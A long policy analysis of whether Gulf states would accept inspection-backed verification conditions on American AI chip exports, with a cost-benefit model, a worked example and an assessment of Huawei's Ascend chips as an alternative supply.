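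The full-scope clause has gaps too. If the parties chose BIS's threshold of 12 million TPP, the clause would miss any cluster of up to about 2,400 A100s. It would also depend on inspectors finding whatever the buyer had failed to declare.

The Ascend chips would be the hardest to check, even after the buyer declared them. Nvidia's location software would not run on them, and the supplier states have no list of their serial numbers to sample from at random. Unless Huawei or the Chinese government provided a list, inspectors would have to rely on the buyer's own inventory and on visits to the racks.

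## Estimating whether Gulf governments would accept

A full-scope clause is useful only if a Gulf government signs it. Nobody has proposed one, so no Gulf government has said publicly whether it would sign. Any estimate has to rest on what each government would gain and lose by signing, and on how it responded to the most similar earlier demands.

### The decision as an inequality

A government that weighs the offer carefully accepts if

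V − C > O − P

V is the value of the conditioned supply: everything the state gains from the chips over a given period, after paying for them, compared with getting no new advanced chips. C is what the state loses through inspection and reduced freedom. Most of C comes from what outsiders might learn during inspections and from the customers and projects the agreement would rule out, with only a small part coming from the work of escorting inspectors around a building.

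O is the state's best outside option if it refuses, such as buying from Huawei or waiting for Washington to drop the condition. P is the penalty for refusing, such as a lower status in the American export control system or a cooler defence relationship.

All four terms have to cover the same period and use the same units, and no item should be counted twice. If a state would lose some American protection by refusing, that loss belongs in P, and the same protection should not also count as a benefit in V. The terms are the rulers' own estimates, so a mistaken belief about Washington affects the decision as much as a correct one.

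V includes only chips that have not yet been delivered, but a full-scope condition imposes burdens at every large site, including those already filled with chips. Each delivery made without the condition therefore makes accepting it less attractive to Gulf governments.

### Reasons to join

Gulf governments have already spent heavily on projects that need American processors. Humain's two November 2026 loans, for example, provide up to $373 million for substations and power lines and up to $293 million for GPUs, according to Nexithon Technologies. A state that has already built the power supply needs to spend less to get a working campus, so each further chip is worth more to it. The past spending is not in itself a reason to accept the condition, since the money is gone whether the state accepts or refuses. Gulf funds also own part of the American AI industry. MGX and the Qatar Investment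 Authority have both invested in Elon Musk's company xAI (Soliman 2026, *AI, the Gulf, and the US*).

The region also depends on American companies as tenants and service providers. Microsoft has committed $15.2 billion in the UAE and Amazon $5.3 billion in Saudi Arabia, according to Responsible Statecraft's *Why Gulf data centers became deliberate targets in Iran War* (2026). Humain's 500-MW site with xAI is to train future versions of xAI's Grok model, according to Humain's release, *HUMAIN Expands Strategic Partnership with NVIDIA*. Abu Dhabi residents renew licences and register cars through TAMM, which CSIS's *If Compute is the New Oil* describes as a joint effort of G42, Microsoft and OpenAI. A state that refused verification might find other chips but still lack customers for them if Washington told these companies to stay away.

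Gulf governments can also use compliance as a selling point. Varghese reports in *UAE gets easier access to US AI chips* that when Washington eased its controls in July 2026, the Emirati minister of state Saeed Al Hajeri called the decision recognition of the country's export-control and compliance framework. The UAE and Saudi Arabia have also proposed "digital embassies", data centres in which a foreign government's data stays under that government's own law. A foreign ministry renting space in one would want evidence that the host runs it honestly. International verification could provide some of that evidence, but the ministry would also want to know what the inspectors could see.

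Finally, Gulf rulers want influence over the rules. Soliman describes their AI spending partly as a bid for "a prime seat at the table". A compute agreement could give them that influence, but only if it included a vote. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would not satisfy them, because it gives the vetoes to the United States and China.

### What the war with Iran changed

Just before the war, many in the Gulf hoped that AI investment would buy protection. Steven Cook of the Council on Foreign Relations called it "the mother of all insurance policies" in Semafor's *Gulf states bet on AI investment to secure US backing*, which described the idea as untested. Iranian strikes tested it on 1 March 2026, when they hit Amazon's data centres in the UAE and knocked out banking apps across the region. Iran's Revolutionary Guards published a list of technology targets that included G42, one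 of only two non-American companies on it. In April, Iran's armed forces released a video threatening Stargate UAE. Reuters places the site near Al Dhafra Air Base, where American troops are stationed.

Responsible Statecraft argues that the Gulf states made their data centres targets by choosing American partners, and that the US increased the danger by using commercial clouds for military work. This explains why Iran chose those targets better than it explains why Iran attacked at all. Iran was firing at Gulf neighbours that hosted American forces, and it would probably have done so even if they had never bought a GPU.

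The war gave Gulf governments more to lose by refusing, because a state under missile attack needs interceptors, intelligence and spare parts from Washington. It also made inspection more dangerous for them, because a declaration that gives the location, layout and power supply of every large cluster would greatly help an enemy plan a strike. The Emirati officials who are considering putting military data inside mountains will not readily share the layout of their clusters with an international secretariat. The inspectors' presence would not offer much protection either. Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981 while it was under IAEA safeguards.

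So far the need for American support seems to have outweighed the doubts. *UAE plans for AI unaffected by Iranian threat to region* (Combs, 2026) reported a forum's view in June that major companies would not abandon the Gulf. Since then all three states have moved closer to American suppliers, the UAE through the July rule, Saudi Arabia through Humain's October expansion with Nvidia, and Qatar through its November deal. But they made these concessions, like their earlier ones, only to Washington.

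### Reasons to hold out

Gulf governments' strongest objection would probably be that inspectors could learn sensitive information from the work done on the chips. *The Gulf sovereignty paradox* points to the questions that users ask an AI system. A national oil company's queries can reveal its production forecasts and trading positions, and a ministry's queries show which emergencies it is preparing for. American operators may already have to hand over such records under the CLOUD Act, a US law that covers data American companies hold abroad. Gulf governments have tolerated that risk, and none has publicly called it a threat to sovereignty. An international inspectorate would let more people read these records, including some from rival states.

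Some of the work is embarrassing as well as secret. CSIS reports that Abu Dhabi and Dubai use AI to search images from thousands of cameras for faces and suspicious behaviour, and warns that such systems could further restrict political dissent. Checks limited to chip counts and total computing would expose little of this. *Global Compute and National Security* (Egan, 2025) recommends privacy-preserving technology to ease partners' worries about sovereignty. In the Gulf, that technology could lower C more than any concession on the number of visits.

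Ties with China make it harder for Gulf governments to accept American security conditions, because doing so may offend Beijing. If China and the United States had both signed an agreement on inspections, accepting inspectors would not offend Beijing, and refusing them might annoy both powers. China is also a demanding partner. In 2025 it twice tightened its licensing of critical mineral exports, which ORF Middle East's *The Gulf's Critical Minerals Balancing Act* describes as a threat to the Gulf's plans for data centres.

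A state outside the agreement might hope to sell computing power to companies that face limits at home. Demand for Gulf capacity is growing even without a treaty. AGSI's *The U.S. Data Center Struggle and the Gulf Offer* cites a Gallup poll in which 70 per cent of Americans opposed AI data centres in their area, and an International Energy Agency estimate that grid constraints could delay about a fifth of planned projects. Marks's *The Landlord Question* describes Saudi interest in a compute exchange that would influence long-term prices as OPEC does for oil. But the most likely customers are American and Chinese companies, whose governments could forbid them to train models abroad, and a state that refused verification would soon have only ageing chips to rent out.

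Resentment is harder to measure because no official has yet had a reason to express it on this subject. Soliman writes that Gulf states want to develop and deploy advanced technology, not just invest in it or consume it. Inside Telecom's *Complete AI Sovereignty Remains Out of Reach for Gulf Countries* predicts that the West will accept the Gulf as "a powerful partner, but not a peer". Governments that already suspect they won't be treated as peers would resent inspections that American sites did not face.

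Gulf governments also have reason to think that Washington will give way. Trump rescinded the Diffusion Rule on the day he landed in Riyadh (Phenomenal World, *Nvidia in the Gulf*, 2026), and fourteen months later the UAE obtained licence-free access for its approved entities. American companies need overseas capacity, which gives them a motive to lobby for further concessions. *Trump's threat on AI data centres could be an opportunity* (Essaid, late November 2026) presents uncertainty in American policy as a possible advantage for the region's own technology companies.

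### How the three governments have answered before

The UAE has usually accepted American conditions and then sought independence in other ways. In its 2009 nuclear agreement with the United States, it gave up enrichment and reprocessing in return for a promise of terms no less favourable than those of any other non-nuclear-weapon state in the Middle East. G42 later gave up Huawei hardware to work with Microsoft. Yet Abu Dhabi's AI university has released K2 Think, a reasoning model based on Alibaba's Qwen and developed with G42 and the American chipmaker Cerebras, and *The Gulf sovereignty paradox* found no evident contractual barrier to this. MGX has invested in the French developer Mistral as well as in Stargate.

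On that record, Abu Dhabi would probably agree to a condition that its neighbours also had to meet, and would object most strongly over military sites. It has the least need to hurry, because its approved entities already receive chips without such a condition.

Saudi Arabia has been more willing to refuse than the UAE. It resisted the nuclear terms the UAE accepted for more than a decade. Washington has pressed it since 2019 over Huawei's role in its phone networks, but Huawei still supplies the 5G network of the Saudi operator STC. Responsible Statecraft writes that both Humain and G42 had to phase out Huawei hardware and leave Chinese platforms, while *The Gulf sovereignty paradox* holds that the kingdom has so far avoided such a break. Both could be right if the terms cover Humain's own data centres but not the national networks. The American announcement of November 2025 mentioned only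 security and reporting requirements.

Saudi Arabia also has the most to gain from future supply. EconoTimes' *HUMAIN Plans Up to 84 Megawatts of AI Capacity With NVIDIA* reports that the country's plan for up to 600,000 Nvidia processors covers sites in the United States as well as the kingdom. Even a fraction of that number would need many more approvals. Evertiq's *AMD Instinct AI infrastructure goes live in Saudi Arabia* (2026) reports that Humain's joint venture with AMD and Cisco plans to add up to 250 MW from 2027, but BIS controls AMD's chips too, so the kingdom would still depend on US approval. It would most likely bargain for a larger allowance and lighter checks, then accept.

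Qatar has smaller ambitions and less to hide. Its government-backed Fanar project builds Arabic-language models, which need far less computing power than frontier systems. Qatar accepted American terms on access and customers in November 2026, and before the war it had obtained a non-binding American security guarantee. It often mediates conflicts, so it might also value a role in an agreement between the United States and China.

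Qatar could push back by withholding helium or natural gas. It supplies over a third of the world's helium, which chip factories need, and much of the natural gas Taiwan uses to generate electricity. Cutting off either would reduce Qatar's income and hurt its best customers, so the threat is not very credible in a dispute over inspections. Qatar seems the most likely of the three to accept, but its existing allowance gives it little reason to do so before 2028.

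Rivalry could delay acceptance by all three governments. The UAE and Saudi Arabia compete for the same customers, and neither will want to open its sites while the other waits for better terms. *The Gulf sovereignty paradox* also observes that building separately weakens their joint bargaining power. A supplier could use both facts by offering all three identical terms and promising, as in the UAE's nuclear agreement, to improve everyone's terms if it improved anyone's.

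### Locked in, or able to play both sides

Analysts disagree about how much choice the Gulf has. LCRS Politica's *Don't Offshore American AI to the Middle East* argues that China cannot make a significantly better offer because it cannot yet produce enough advanced chips. Inside Telecom describes the region as tied to a Western "kill switch". If both are right, O is small and suppliers can ask for a lot.

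Before the war, CSIS considered China a viable alternative for Saudi Arabia and the UAE because Chinese chips, though less advanced, come with fewer export restrictions. Soliman also sees viable routes that bypass Washington, though they are longer and more complex. Fast Company's *Can Trump's AI diplomacy succeed or is it doomed to fail* (2025) doubts that access to Nvidia chips is enough to restore American influence in the region. Al Majalla's *Could China gatecrash the US-Gulf AI wedding?* describes cheap, open Chinese models as part of a strategy of "technological hedging", or keeping ties with both the US and China.

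Much of this disagreement disappears when chips are considered separately. Gulf governments can work with both the United States and China on models, networks and investment. A ministry can run a Chinese model, use a Huawei phone network and borrow from a Chinese bank. But a frontier AI campus needs the best chips, and Gulf governments have almost no alternative to American suppliers for those. Even K2 Think ran on American hardware.

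A government that hedges by keeping its freedom in the other areas can still run useful AI services through a long dispute over chips, so it can wait. Alexander Hamilton Society commentary attributes the hedging to American agreements with the region being isolated from one another. That explanation would favour a single bargain covering chips, cloud services and defence, though Washington would then have more to lose by enforcing it.

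### A worked example: a 1-GW campus

The estimate of 320,000 processors for 1 GW comes from the totals for Humain's 84-MW programme, which combine two phases with different hardware. *Nvidia and Japan unveil world's first national AI infrastructure* (James, 2026) describes a Japanese project that serves as a check on this estimate.

| Project | Processors | Power | Processors per MW | Number at 1 GW |
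|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humain, first phase (Nvidia B300) | About 6,000 | 14 MW | 429 | 429,000 |
| Humain, second phase (Nvidia Vera Rubin) | About 21,000 | 70 MW | 300 | 300,000 |
| Humain, both phases | About 27,000 | 84 MW | 321 | 321,000 |
| Noetra consortium, Japan (Nvidia Rubin) | 27,500 | 140 MW | 196 | 196,000 |

Humain's second phase and the Japanese project use the same generation of chips, so their chips per gigawatt probably differ because they count power differently. One may count only the power used by the servers, and the other the power used by the whole site, including cooling. A 1 GW campus might hold 200,000 to 430,000 processors, and 320,000 is a reasonable middle figure.

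At $30 billion for 1 GW, Stargate UAE would cost about $94,000 per processor, including the building. Humain's GPU loan, for about 25 MW, implies that the processors alone cost about $12 billion per gigawatt, though the loan may not cover their full price.

Suppose a Gulf government is planning such a campus and looks five years ahead. The values below are invented, and only their relative sizes matter.

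| Term | Meaning here | Value ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|
| V | Net benefit of 320,000 American processors | 20 |
| C | Inspections, exposed information and forbidden work | 6 |
| O | Net benefit of a campus with Ascend chips | 8 |
| P | Lost goodwill, trade and defence cooperation | 3 |

Accepting is worth 20 − 6 = 14 and refusing is worth 8 − 3 = 5, so the government accepts. With the other terms fixed, it would refuse only if V fell below 11, C rose above 15, or O, the value of the Ascend option, rose above 17, which is 85 per cent of the value of the American option. Without the penalty, the government would still accept, by 14 to 8.

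Waiting changes the answer more easily. Suppose the government refuses and expects to learn within a year whether Washington will drop the condition. A year's delay costs a fifth of the five-year benefit, so unconditioned American chips would then be worth 16, more than the 14 from signing now. If Washington stands firm and withdraws its offer, the government gets a late Ascend campus worth 6.4, less the penalty of 3. Writing q for the probability that Washington gives way, waiting is better when

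16q + 3.4(1 − q) > 14

which means that q must exceed about 84 per cent. Few governments could be so confident. But if Washington leaves the offer open, a government that loses its bet can simply sign a year late, for four fifths of the original 14, or 11.2. The necessary confidence then drops to 58 per cent.

| Cost of inspection (C) | Confidence needed if the offer expires | Confidence needed if it stays open |
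|---|---|---|
| 6 | 84% | 58% |
| 10 | 52% | 25% |

The belief that Washington will back down is therefore the factor that could lead a Gulf government to refuse, and a weaker belief is enough when inspections are intrusive. A supplier would gain more from a firm deadline and less intrusive checks than from harsher threats. Under the values assumed here, even a government certain that Washington would eventually back down should sign if the dispute would last more than eighteen months.

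All of this assumes that deliveries stop during the dispute. If they continued, as they would under the UAE's current exemption, the government would lose nothing by waiting and would have no reason to sign until deliveries stopped.

### Signing and then opening the door

A foreign ministry may sign the agreement, but operators and security services decide how an inspection goes. In Abu Dhabi, the national security adviser also controls the main Emirati operator, so the official who could order full cooperation may have the most to protect. A government can obstruct inspectors without openly breaking its promise, for example by delaying their visas for months, classifying a data hall as military, or describing a chip cluster as telephone equipment.

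Saudi Arabia's nuclear history shows that a government can sign a verification agreement while accepting few inspections. The kingdom had a full-scope safeguards agreement with the IAEA for years, but a protocol meant for states with very little nuclear material suspended most routine inspections. In 2023 it announced that it would give up the protocol. The arrangement was legal and did little harm while the kingdom had almost no nuclear material. A similar exemption for states with few declared chips would be more dangerous, because tens of thousands of chips can arrive within months.

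The most informative early sign of acceptance would be a complete chip inventory, including old chips and any from Huawei, before the first conditional delivery. Inspectors could compare the inventory with electricity use. In Saudi Arabia, for example, Humain is financing far more grid capacity than its new chips will use, so a rise in electricity use with no change in the inventory would need an explanation.

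Another sign that a government is serious would be naming one authority with the legal power to enter any site, including G42's or a ministry's. A serious government would also issue inspectors long-term visas before they asked, and tell operators to change customer contracts that forbid sharing usage records.

A trial visit would test cooperation better than any of these preparations, provided the inspectors chose the site. A tour of Stargate UAE's newest hall would be weak evidence, because American companies help to run it and everyone expects visitors. Short-notice access to an older Emirati or Saudi site with government customers would be much stronger evidence. If the host offered a different building or asked for several weeks to prepare, the supplier should find out why before approving a large shipment.

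## Measuring the Huawei alternative

In the worked example, a Gulf government would refuse the condition only if a campus of Ascend chips were worth more than 85 per cent as much to it as the American one. Huawei is far from being able to offer that. If it sent the Gulf a tenth of a year's output in 2027, the chips would replace about 10 per cent of the campus's capacity to train models and 25 per cent of its capacity to run them, measured against Nvidia's B300. Against Nvidia's newer Rubin processors, the figures are about 3 and 9 per cent. By September 2026 nobody had confirmed a completed export of Ascend chips.

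### How the chips compare

Huawei's main AI chip in 2025 was the Ascend 910C, which has 128 GB of memory and performs about 0.8 petaflops in 16-bit arithmetic (a petaflop is 1,000 trillion operations per second). The 950 series followed in 2026 in two versions. The 950PR has cheaper memory and is meant for recommender systems and for processing users' prompts to a model. The 950DT has faster memory and is meant for training models and generating their answers. *Groundbreaking SuperPoD Interconnect* (Xu, 2025) gives Huawei's planned specifications up to the Ascend 970. In September 2026, according to e-works' *智启新未来，打造智能世界的硅基黑土地*, Huawei moved the 960DT three quarters earlier, to early 2027, and the 960PR one quarter earlier, to the third quarter of 2027.

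| Chip | Available | 8-bit speed (petaflops) | Memory (GB) | Memory bandwidth (TB per second) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950DT | 2026 | 1 | 144 | 4 |
| Ascend 960DT | Early 2027 | 2 | About 250 | 8, as planned in 2025 |
| Ascend 970 | 2028 | 4 | Not settled | At least 12 |
| Nvidia B300 | 2025 | 5 | 288 | 8 |
| Nvidia Rubin | 2026 | 17 | 288 | 22 |

Huawei's own comparison implies that one Nvidia Rubin processor has about as much computing power as 17 Ascend 950DTs. Xu promised that a system of 8,192 Ascend 950DTs would have 6.7 times the computing power of Nvidia's NVL144, which contains 72 Rubins.

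The 960PR may do better in 4-bit arithmetic, which developers use mainly for running models. Its 4-bit speed is double what observers had expected, according to *Huawei details AI accelerator roadmap, pulls in next-generation Ascend NPUs* (Shilov, 2026). If observers expected the 4 petaflops in the 2025 plan, the chip would reach about 8 petaflops, a little over half the speed of a B300. Peddie (2026) cautions in *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* that some of the new figures still need a datasheet to confirm them.

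### Larger systems and less familiar software

Huawei tries to make up for weak chips by joining more of them together. Eric Xu has conceded that a single Ascend chip lags behind Nvidia's but is confident that large systems can compete, according to Yicai Global's *China's Huawei to Debut Flagship Supernode at WAIC*. Dong and Bai (2026) report in *华为发布新一代AI算力基础设施* that the largest 960 system will have 4,096 chips, up from 1,024 in the previous generation. Both are much smaller than the systems of 15,488 and 8,192 chips that Huawei announced a year earlier. A full 960 system would provide 8,000 petaflops, about as much as 1,600 B300s or 480 Rubins.

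In clusters of conventional servers, communication between chips takes up more than 40 per cent of training time, according to e-works. In Huawei's simulation of a 100,000-chip cluster, building it from 4,096-chip systems instead of eight-chip servers let the chips use 2.75 times as much of their theoretical speed. The simulation compared one Ascend cluster with another, and Nvidia's customers also use tightly linked racks, so the result does not show that Huawei has caught up with Nvidia.

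Software is a further obstacle, because most AI developers rely on CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform, rather than Huawei's equivalent, CANN. In early 2026 Huawei announced that CANN was fully open source and supported PyTorch and vLLM, two popular tools for building and running models. That would let a ministry run an existing open model without much new code. The obstacle is greater for a laboratory training a frontier model, which writes far more of its own code and has to keep tens of thousands of chips working together for months.

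Chinese developers' choices suggest that this difference matters. DeepSeek and other leading Chinese laboratories still train largely on Nvidia chips but use more Chinese chips to run the finished models, according to Al-Eqtisadiah's *هواوي" تستعد للكشف عن رد الصين على رقائق "إنفيديا" للذكاء الاصطناعي* (2026). These laboratories have stronger political reasons than any Gulf company to train on Ascend, and much easier access to Huawei's engineers.

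### Why running a model is easier

A language model writes its answer one word or part of a word at a time. For each one, the chip has to read the model from memory again, so memory bandwidth often limits speed more than arithmetic does. A 950DT can read a 100 GB model 40 times a second, a B300 80 times and a Rubin 220 times. The 950DT is therefore half as fast as the B300 for this work, although it has only a fifth of the B300's arithmetic speed. The 960DT would match the B300's memory bandwidth if it meets the 2025 plan.

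The advantage does not extend to reading long prompts, which takes a lot of arithmetic, and a chip that does it slowly keeps the user waiting for the first word. A Gulf government could still run an Arabic assistant for its civil servants on Ascend chips by buying more of them, but it could not buy nearly enough to train a frontier model.

### How many chips Huawei can make

Estimates of Huawei's output differ partly because some are based on its capacity, some on its production targets, and some on the supply of its scarcest component. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make at most 200,000 Ascend chips that year and would deliver most or all of them within China. Three months later, Bloomberg reported that the company planned to make about 600,000 910Cs in 2026, and up to 1.6 million dies (the pieces of silicon inside the chips) for the whole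 Ascend range. Since a 910C contains two dies, that would be enough for 800,000 chips. The research firm SemiAnalysis expected a memory shortage to keep output much lower. It estimated that CXMT, China's main memory maker, could supply enough for only 250,000 to 300,000 910Cs in 2026.

Huawei's announcements allow a rough check. It had installed more than 300 of its 384-chip systems by September 2025 and more than 1,000 a year later. If every system was full, the additional 700 contained about 270,000 chips. This count excludes chips in ordinary servers and the 950 series, so total output was higher, but 800,000 a year is still a generous figure for 2027.

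Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, use the number of chips and their speed to estimate that Huawei will produce roughly a twenty-fifth as much total computing power as Nvidia. At that ratio, if Nvidia made 8 million processors like those in the 1-GW campus, Huawei's entire production would match the computing power of the campus's 320,000 processors.

Export controls limit both the processor and the memory in Huawei's AI chips. Huawei's manufacturers cannot buy ASML's extreme-ultraviolet machines, so they print fine features with older equipment, which takes more steps and ruins more chips. Huawei also cannot buy the latest AI memory from SK Hynix, Samsung or Micron. Its 950 series is the first to use memory that Huawei designed itself, but the company has released few details about how that memory is produced. Somala and Bye expect Huawei to improve substantially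 by 2030 but not to catch up.

Chinese customers want more chips than Huawei can make. DeepSeek alone plans to use at least 160,000 950DTs in a data centre in Inner Mongolia, equal to a fifth of an annual output of 800,000. According to Al-Eqtisadiah, Huawei recently raised the 950DT's price by 60 per cent and told customers that components were scarce. *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China's AI chip market* (Deng, 2026) describes Nvidia losing ground in China, which will probably increase domestic demand. Any chips that Huawei sends to Riyadh therefore reduce the supply available to Chinese companies that want them.

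### Replacing the 1-GW campus

The American campus in the example has 320,000 processors. The table shows how many Ascend chips would do the same work, comparing the chips by 8-bit speed for training and by memory bandwidth for running models.

| Work to be matched | 950DTs needed | 960DTs needed | 960DTs as a share of 800,000 a year | Extra power with 960DTs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training, against B300s | 1.6 million | 800,000 | 100% | 1.4 GW |
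| Running models, against B300s | 640,000 | 320,000 | 40% | About none |
| Training, against Rubins | 5.4 million | 2.7 million | 340% | 7 GW |
| Running models, against Rubins | 1.8 million | 880,000 | 110% | 1.6 GW |

The power figures are the least certain, because Huawei has not published the electricity use of the 950 or 960. SemiAnalysis estimated that a CloudMatrix 384 draws about 560 kilowatts, or 1.5 kilowatts per chip, and uses 2.3 times as much electricity per operation as a comparable Nvidia system. The table assumes 3 kilowatts for each 960DT, including cooling. At 2 kilowatts each, the 1.6 million 950DTs would need 3.2 gigawatts, more than three times the power of the original campus. Huawei is trying to reduce the difference with new optical connectors, which save more than 550 kilowatts in the 960 system, or about 130 watts per chip.

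Gulf states have cheap energy and could add another gigawatt or two of power more easily than Huawei could supply the chips. But a site with a grid connection fixed at 1 GW could power only about 330,000 960DTs, which would do around 40 per cent of the training work of the B300 campus.

The number of chips a Gulf buyer could get depends on its share of Huawei's production. The next table assumes a tenth of output, which would be a large concession by Huawei's customers in China. It also assumes that output doubles to 1.6 million by 2029 and that the 970, planned for 2028, is available in quantity by then.

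| Year | Chips for the Gulf | Training capacity replaced | Capacity for running models replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 80,000 960DTs | 10% of a B300 campus, 3% of a Rubin one | 25% of a B300 campus, 9% of a Rubin one |
| 2029 | 160,000 970s | 40% of a B300 campus, 12% of a Rubin one | 75% of a B300 campus, 27% of a Rubin one |

The 2029 figures are speculative, but if they are right, Huawei could become a serious supplier of chips for running models while remaining a poor one for frontier training. Nvidia's Rubin is the fairer comparison in both years, because a government that refuses verification gives up future American chips, not 2025 ones. Nvidia will also have chips newer than Rubin by 2029.

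### What Huawei has offered abroad

In August 2026 Huawei bid to build AI data centres for the Egyptian government. *Huawei bid to build Egypt's AI data centres, US counters* (Stan, 2026) describes an offer of 1,408 chips from the 950 series for training and 600 more, either from that series or older 910Bs, for two clusters that would run finished models. Huawei proposed to finish in 12 months. For training, the whole order would be equivalent to a few hundred of Nvidia's best processors.

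The State Department began assembling a rival bid from Nvidia, AMD and Microsoft days before Xi Jinping was due in Cairo. Al-Monitor's *China's Xi to visit Egypt for first time in decade* (2026) connects the bid with growing military ties between China and Egypt, including joint drills that month. On 6 September, after Xi's visit, Adeli's *Egypt, the Newest Front in the US-China AI Race* (2026) still described the sale as one that might be completed.

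The Egyptian offer was slightly better than those Huawei had made in the Gulf and Southeast Asia in 2025. Those earlier offers were for a couple of thousand chips, and Huawei offered only its second-best model because it could not make enough 910Cs.

| Place | What Huawei or another Chinese company offered | Chips known to have been delivered |
|---|---|---|
| Gulf and Southeast Asia, 2025 | A couple of thousand of Huawei's second-best chips | None |
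| Malaysia, 2025 and 2026 | A plan for 3,000 Ascend chips, withdrawn a day after a deputy minister announced it; later, possible use in a $494 million national project | None |
| Egypt, 2026 | 2,008 chips | None by early September |
| Latin America, 2026 | Possible deployment | None |
| Saudi Arabia, 2026 | AI models and other technology from Chinese companies | No Ascend chips |

Malaysia was considering Huawei for its national project in September 2026 (Stan, 2026, *Malaysia weighs Huawei AI chips despite a US warning*). Huawei was at an even earlier stage in Latin America, its regional cloud chief told Patrick (2026, *Huawei considering deploying Ascend AI chips in Latin America, cloud chief says*).

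Saudi Arabia is open to other Chinese technology. *Chinese tech firms deepen ties in Saudi Arabia* (Warner, 2026) describes the arrival of Chinese AI, robotaxis and factories. The kingdom has also chosen the Chinese developer MiniMax for an Arabic model, according to Al-Monitor's *China holds its ground in Middle East AI race* (2026). Huawei opened a cloud region in Riyadh in 2023, and Alibaba's cloud business operates there through a joint venture with STC. These ties give Chinese companies customers and local staff, which would make a later chip sale easier, but they do not help a buyer that needs a large training cluster now.

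Gulf customers may get access to Ascend chips sooner by renting them than by buying them. Huawei planned to start renting out Ascend 950 clusters in global markets on 30 November 2026, according to TechNode's *Huawei sets commercial launch dates for Ascend 950 AI cluster cloud service* (2026). The chips could stay in China, so the customer wouldn't need a site or a power supply. But the same shortage would limit the service, and a Gulf ministry would have to send its data to a Chinese company.

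### What an Ascend buyer risks

On 13 May 2025, the day it said it would rescind the Diffusion Rule, BIS issued guidance on Chinese AI chips. BIS first announced that using Ascend chips "anywhere in the world" violated US export controls. After criticism from Beijing, it changed the announcement to a warning about the risks of using them. The guidance itself, which names the Ascend 910B, 910C and 910D, remained in place.

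The legal argument is that an advanced Chinese chip probably depended on American software or equipment, so it falls under the foreign direct product rule. Making it for Huawei would have required an American licence, which the manufacturer probably did not have. Under a regulation called General Prohibition 10, anyone who buys, sells, installs, services or uses the chip, knowing it was made without the required licence, also commits a violation.

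The guidance applies this presumption to the three chips it names and to any other Chinese-designed chip that exceeds the American performance limits. The 950DT has a TPP of 8,000, well above the cut-off of 4,800. BIS makes an exception for buying a chip to test it or take it apart.

A company that violates the prohibition could face a civil fine of more than $370,000 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater, for each violation. Criminal penalties go up to $1 million and 20 years in prison. A Saudi ministry is unlikely to face an American court, but it needs American licences. BIS could refuse to license Humain's next order or drop G42 from the list of approved entities, and either would hurt the buyer far more than a fine would. Gulf banks and contractors would also have reason to avoid an Ascend project.

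In May 2025 China's commerce ministry warned that anyone who helped enforce the American measures might be breaking Chinese law. A Gulf company that publicly cancelled an Ascend order and cited the guidance could therefore face penalties in China. Because a company that never places an order avoids this risk, the warning probably makes Gulf companies less willing to begin talks with Huawei.

The guidance would also conflict with a full-scope condition. A government that declared its Ascend chips would give Washington evidence that its operators had broken American law. Unless BIS authorised the continued use of declared chips, buyers would have a strong reason to hide them. An authorisation limited to already installed chips at sites open to inspectors would address this problem without encouraging new purchases.

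### If China stays out and sells freely

Suppose the United States and its partners adopt the condition and Beijing encourages Huawei to supply anyone who refuses it. A Gulf government with 80,000 960DTs in 2027 would recover 17.5 per cent of the value of the B300 campus, if training and running models are weighted equally. In the worked example, the American chips were worth $20 billion, so the Ascend option would be worth $3.5 billion instead of the $8 billion assumed there. After the $3 billion penalty for refusing, the government would have $0.5 billion left, compared with $14 billion if it accepted.

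The same calculation for 2029 gives an Ascend option worth $11.5 billion. The government should still accept, but if inspections cost it $10 billion instead of $6 billion, its advantage from accepting would shrink to $1.5 billion. Suppliers could not rely on Huawei's weakness forever, especially if their condition were intrusive.

Beijing could also send the Gulf more than a tenth of the output. If it sent 160,000 960DTs in 2027, as many chips as DeepSeek's data centre is due to have, they would replace a fifth of the B300 campus's training capacity. Beijing might do this to win an important ally or to break up the agreement, but that would hold back its own AI companies when they were already short of chips.

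The purchase would harm the agreement more than it would help the buyer. At 40 per cent of their maximum speed, 80,000 960DTs could perform 10²⁷ operations in about six months, which is the size of the illustrative frontier run that an agreement with a high cap might be designed to prevent. A purchase that replaced only a tenth of what the buyer lost could therefore break the cap. The chips in the Egyptian order would take about 40 years to complete the same run, but only two weeks to reach the 10²⁴-operation limit in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues.

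Under a full-scope condition, a buyer could not keep an uninspected Ascend site and still receive Nvidia processors. Only a government willing to rely entirely on Huawei's limited supply would avoid inspection.

### If China joins and applies the same condition

If China joined the agreement, it would refuse to permit large Ascend exports to a country that had not accepted verification. The Ascend option would then be worth almost nothing, and a government that refused verification would lose the $3 billion penalty without getting a campus. It could only wait, smuggle chips or get by with those it already had. Huawei could also give inspectors the serial numbers they would need for random checks.

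China would give up little current revenue by joining, since Huawei exports hardly any AI chips, but it would lose a future market and want something in return. Access to better memory or chipmaking equipment would be an obvious request, but granting it would remove the shortage that makes the Ascend alternative so weak. Equal status among the suppliers would be a safer concession, and without it Beijing is unlikely to enforce the condition, because Washington could change the terms alone.

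The text would have to deal with three ways around such a commitment. China should have to list all existing Ascend contracts on the day it joins, to avoid another dispute like the one over its reactors at Chashma. The condition should also cover rented computing power, because Huawei can serve a Gulf customer from a data centre in China. The suppliers also need to watch for orders just below the threshold. The 1,408 training chips in the Egyptian bid total about 11.3 million TPP, slightly under the 12 million in BIS's November rule, so three or four similar orders for separate sites could pass without inspection.

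If Washington exempted the UAE, Beijing would have little reason to keep refusing Saudi Arabia, and a Chinese exemption would likewise leave Washington little reason to hold out. That could discourage both from granting waivers, but the first open waiver might also end the condition everywhere.

### The bargaining value of a small offer

Huawei's bid in Egypt was too small to replace much, yet it led the State Department to approach three of America's largest technology companies. The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China’s best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026) treats Egypt and Malaysia as part of an ambition to compete worldwide, and Washington evidently sees them the same way. A Gulf government could reasonably conclude that a few thousand Ascend chips would get it better terms on several hundred thousand Nvidia chips.

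In the worked example, a government that is more than 58 per cent confident that Washington will drop the condition does better to wait, provided the offer stays open. The value of the Ascend campus does not affect that figure. A government that is 50 per cent confident would therefore sign, but if a Huawei bid raised its confidence to 65 per cent, it would wait, even if it never intended to install Huawei's chips.

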